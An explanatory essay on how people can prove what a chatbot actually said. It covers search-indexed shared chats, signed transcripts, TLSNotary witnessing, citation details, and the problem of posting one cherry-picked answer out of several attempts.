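Many people hesitate to share a link because of privacy, with good reason. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's sharing window had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", and smaller text below explained that this allowed the chat "to be shown in web searches". Some users ticked it without understanding what it did. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the magazine Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 public ChatGPT conversations through Google.

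OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025). On 31 July its security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option because people could too easily share things by accident.

Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, explains why users misunderstood the option to make a shared chat "discoverable". The word is jargon, and to understand the option a person has to know that a link can be public yet impossible to guess, and that a website can choose whether search engines list its pages. People also click through dialogue boxes without reading them. Hardly anyone who wants to show a chat to a friend also wants it in Google, so a sensible user might conclude that the option didn't do that.

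The numbers grew as researchers looked further. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes one researcher's collection, which included what seemed to be confidential contracts. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reported on 11 August that more than 100,000 conversations were still accessible after OpenAI had tried to remove them. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* found shared conversations on the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. These counts may overlap, so their sum could overstate the total.

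A year later, in July 2026, Reddit users discovered a search phrase that also made Google list shared Claude chats, some of which reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports that the phrase soon stopped working, but that many of the links still opened for anyone who had them. On 27 July, Axios could no longer find the conversations through Google but could still find documents and small programs that people had made with Claude and shared (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026).

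Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats, and that a chat becomes searchable only after somebody posts its link where a search engine can find it. People who offer a shared chat as evidence post its link in public. Anthropic says that every shared page now carries a standard instruction for search engines not to list it. Major search engines follow that instruction, but archives and other services that copy web pages don't have to. OpenAI says only that its shared pages are "not intended for search-engine indexing".

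An archived copy is useful as evidence because it survives when the creator deletes the link and was made by someone with no stake in the argument, but it is bad for privacy. People can get most of the benefit with little loss of privacy by asking the disputed question in a new chat that contains nothing personal. They can then share the whole conversation without needing to crop it.

### Signed transcripts

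A shared link works only while the company hosts the page and the user leaves it up. A digital signature would let the company vouch for an answer permanently, wherever the text went. The company keeps a long secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software reduces a record of the answer to a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the record, and signs the hash with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature matches a record, but only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature.

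In 2023 the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard's law library published a proposal that chatbot companies sign transcripts. To show why this was needed, its author presented a ChatGPT exchange about signatures beside a screenshot of the same exchange in which he had typed a different answer into the page. He wanted companies to adopt C2PA, a standard that software firms and newsrooms had designed for attaching signed histories to pictures, video and audio.

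Text was harder to sign because a copied paragraph has no file to carry the signature. The proposal suggested a download button that would give users the answer, possibly as a PDF, with the signed record inside. The record could state the model, the time, the prompt, whether a safeguard had replaced the original answer, and whether the exchange came from a longer discussion. That last detail would expose many cropped transcripts. The author acknowledged that such a record might reveal too much about the user.

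He also suggested a shared database in which companies would deposit the hash and date of everything their models generated. A reader could then look up a passage without help from the person quoting it. But changing one comma changes the hash, so the database would need to recognise near matches. It would then have the same weakness as a watermark, because an answer with "not" deleted would still be a near match.

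Guan (2026), in *AEX*, offers a detailed design, meant for the interfaces through which software sends requests to a language model. It works in five steps:

1. The user's software sends the prompt and asks for a signed record. It can add a random number, which makes it harder to pass off an old record as a new one.
2. The company's server writes the request in a standard form and computes its hash.
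3. The model answers, and the server computes the answer's hash.
4. The server signs the two hashes together and returns the signed record with the answer.
5. A reader who has the request and the answer computes both hashes again, compares them with the record, and checks the signature against the company's public key.

If either text has changed, the hashes don't match.

Chatbots usually send an answer in many small pieces, so the design also has to detect missing ones. It keeps a running hash that starts from the request, and mixes in the hash of each piece, H, as it arrives:

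chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ)

Dropping, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the signature covers. If a user removed the closing paragraph of warnings from an answer, the record would fail the check.

Guan notes that a valid record shows only that the company signed this answer as the reply to this request. It doesn't show that the answer is true, that the company used the model it named, or that there was no hidden prompt. Hidden prompts matter most for staged answers. In a developer's interface, the request normally contains the earlier messages of the conversation, so signing all of it would reveal if someone had cropped them out. But in an ordinary chatbot, if the signature covered only the typed prompt and not custom instructions or memory, a staged answer would still have a valid signature. The design lets a company sign a second hash of the request as the model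 finally received it, but readers could use that hash only if somebody published the full text behind it.

A signature would also help readers confirm which model wrote an answer, which a screenshot can't show. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models, in which 45.83% of the services failed a check of the model's identity. Someone who quotes a famous chatbot through such a service may be quoting a different one, and the service couldn't produce the real company's signature.

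Guan tested the design on one computer with a simulator in place of a language model. Checking a record typically took less than 1.5 milliseconds in each of the five scenarios, so speed isn't an obstacle. The test couldn't show how the design would work at the scale of a real chatbot.

### Why chatbots don't sign their answers

In March 2026 the blogger meawoppl wrote that no major AI company signed its models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic describe sharing through links in their current help pages, from late 2026, and don't mention signatures there.

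The blogger calls signing "an afternoon of engineering work" and thinks the real obstacle is money. People who never paid for a signed answer can trust it without asking the model themselves, so a company that charges for each request would lose some requests. One signed analysis of a contract, for example, might serve a hundred readers. This could matter for expensive analyses, but it doesn't explain much about why everyday chatbot answers are unsigned, because people already copy them freely and few would pay to ask again whether a rumour is true.

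Other explanations seem at least as likely. A company can never disown an answer it has signed, so an embarrassing one would circulate with proof that it was real. When Google faced screenshots of absurd search answers in 2024, it could say that it had been unable to reproduce some of them, and signatures would have removed that defence. Signing would also have protected Google from the fake answer about the Golden Gate Bridge, but only if people had been in the habit of asking for signatures, because a missing signature isn't suspicious when hardly anybody attaches one. The first company to sign its answers would therefore face the embarrassment immediately, while the protection would take years to arrive.

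### A witness to the connection

A user may not need the company's help to prove what a chatbot said. The chatbot's server sends answers to the browser over a connection encrypted with a protocol called TLS, but a recording of this traffic doesn't prove what the server sent.

At the start of a TLS connection, the browser and the server agree on a secret key. Each message carries a code computed with that key, which the browser uses to check that the message came from the server and wasn't altered on the way. But the user's computer has the same key, so the user can write any message and compute a correct code for it. The server never signs the text itself. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* concludes that a session recorded by the user alone is as convincing as a screenshot.

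TLSNotary is a protocol that lets a user prove what a website sent by adding a second party called a notary. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* explains that the user and the notary each hold only a share of the key, so they have to work together to encrypt a request or decrypt a reply. The notary sees only encrypted data, so it doesn't learn what the user asked. It reveals its share only after the user has committed to the contents of the session, when it is too late to forge anything. The notary can then sign a statement that the session was genuine, which anyone can check later. The website doesn't have to do anything and can't tell that a notary is involved.

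Readers then have to trust the notary, because a notary and a user could invent a session together. One way to reduce that risk is to require statements from several independent notaries, so that a forger would have to corrupt several of them.

Two people who are arguing can more simply have one ask the chatbot the question while the other acts as notary, who then needs to trust nobody else. Onlookers can't rule out collusion, but they have little reason to suspect it when the notary was hoping for the opposite answer.

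TLSNotary stresses that nobody can add a notary after a session has ended. But chatbot companies store old conversations, so a user could reopen one with a notary present and prove that the company's server sent the saved text on the day it was reopened. The same method would work for the page that shows the user's custom instructions, though that page shows the current instructions, which may differ from those in effect when the chatbot answered. The user can also choose to reveal only part of a session, so readers should ask for all of it.

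### What to publish with a quotation

Few people arguing about a politician will run a cryptographic protocol, but anyone who quotes a chatbot can still give readers most of what they need by adding a few details in ordinary words.

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | An old or weak model's mistake passes for a current one's |
| Date | Readers can't tell whether the model, or the web pages it searched, have changed since |
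| Full prompt, with earlier messages | A leading question or a role-play looks like a neutral request |
| Settings: web search, memory, custom instructions | A hidden instruction may have determined the answer |
| Number of attempts, and what the others said | A rare answer looks typical |
| Link to the conversation | Readers have only the quoter's word that the chatbot wrote the text |

The details of how a chatbot answer was obtained fit in one line under a screenshot, with the model's name followed by "3 December 2026, search on, memory and custom instructions off, asked once, full conversation linked". Academic citation styles include some of these details. In 2023 the Modern Language Association, which sets the style for much of the humanities, recommended putting the prompt where the title of a work would go, but it didn't ask writers to say how many times they had tried the prompt.

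The exact prompt is the most useful item because readers can test it. Suppose the model answers "true" to the question only 30% of the time. If ten readers each ask once in a new chat, about three will get "true", and it will be obvious that the original answer was a fluke. Readers need to report every result, since partisans can select among their own attempts just as the original poster did. The test works best soon after the post, before the company changes the model.

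Some communities prefer a ban. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, mainly because they were often wrong, looked convincing and took seconds to produce. That was reasonable for a site where volunteers have to check the answers. A forum for political debate might want a narrower rule, because a ban on posting any chatbot text would also stop people from quoting a chatbot to show that it is biased or dangerous. Bans are also hard to enforce against people who paraphrase.

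Stop Citing AI is a web page that people can send to anyone who argues by quoting a chatbot. It asks readers not to pass on an answer "as if that's authoritative", and compares a language model to somebody who has read thousands of books but can't remember where they read what. The comparison is a good description of a model answering from memory, but it fits a chatbot with web search less well, since that chatbot can name the page it used.

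### One answer out of five

None of these remedies deals well with selective sharing. Without forging anything, a user can ask a neutral question in five new chats, get "false" four times and "true" once, and post only the "true" answer.

| Remedy | What it proves about the posted answer | Whether it reveals the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The text probably came from the model | No |
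| Shared link | The company's website holds this prompt and this answer | No |
| Company's signature | The company returned this answer to this prompt | No |
| Notarised session | The website sent this text while a witness was taking part | No, unless the same witness took part in all five and says so |
| Full citation | Nothing beyond the user's word, unless it includes a link | Yes, if she is honest about the number of attempts |

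Someone who asks a chatbot the same question in five separate conversations could get a valid link, signature or notary's statement for each answer and publish only one. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab imagined a record that would also show whether an exchange was part of a longer discussion, but it would correctly show the published exchange as standalone and wouldn't reveal the other four.

The result depends partly on how she repeats the question. If she asks five times in one conversation, a link to the whole conversation shows all five answers, but a link to a single response does not. If she presses the button that makes ChatGPT answer again, her account keeps the alternatives as numbered versions. *Urgent regression* (2026), a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, reports that the arrows for switching between versions had started disappearing when the user reloaded the page. OpenAI's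 help pages don't say whether a shared link shows the other versions. A reply in *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, another forum thread, says that users can recover every prompt and answer by downloading their account data. She could publish that file, but she could also edit it first or use a second account.

A company could state on a shared page how many other times the same account had asked the identical question that day. A user could avoid the count by changing a word each time, and many users would dislike a public note about their other conversations, even one that revealed only a number.

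An honest count would badly hurt her case, because four "false" answers outweigh one "true". So the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave the count out or lie about it.

A test works if both sides agree on it before anyone sees an answer. They choose the chatbot and the wording, and one of them asks the question once, in a new chat with memory and custom instructions off, while the other watches. Asking the same question privately beforehand doesn't give the asker an advantage, because the chatbot generates a new answer in the watched chat. The asker could still have tried different wordings in private to find one that usually gives "true", so the opponent or a neutral person should write the question.
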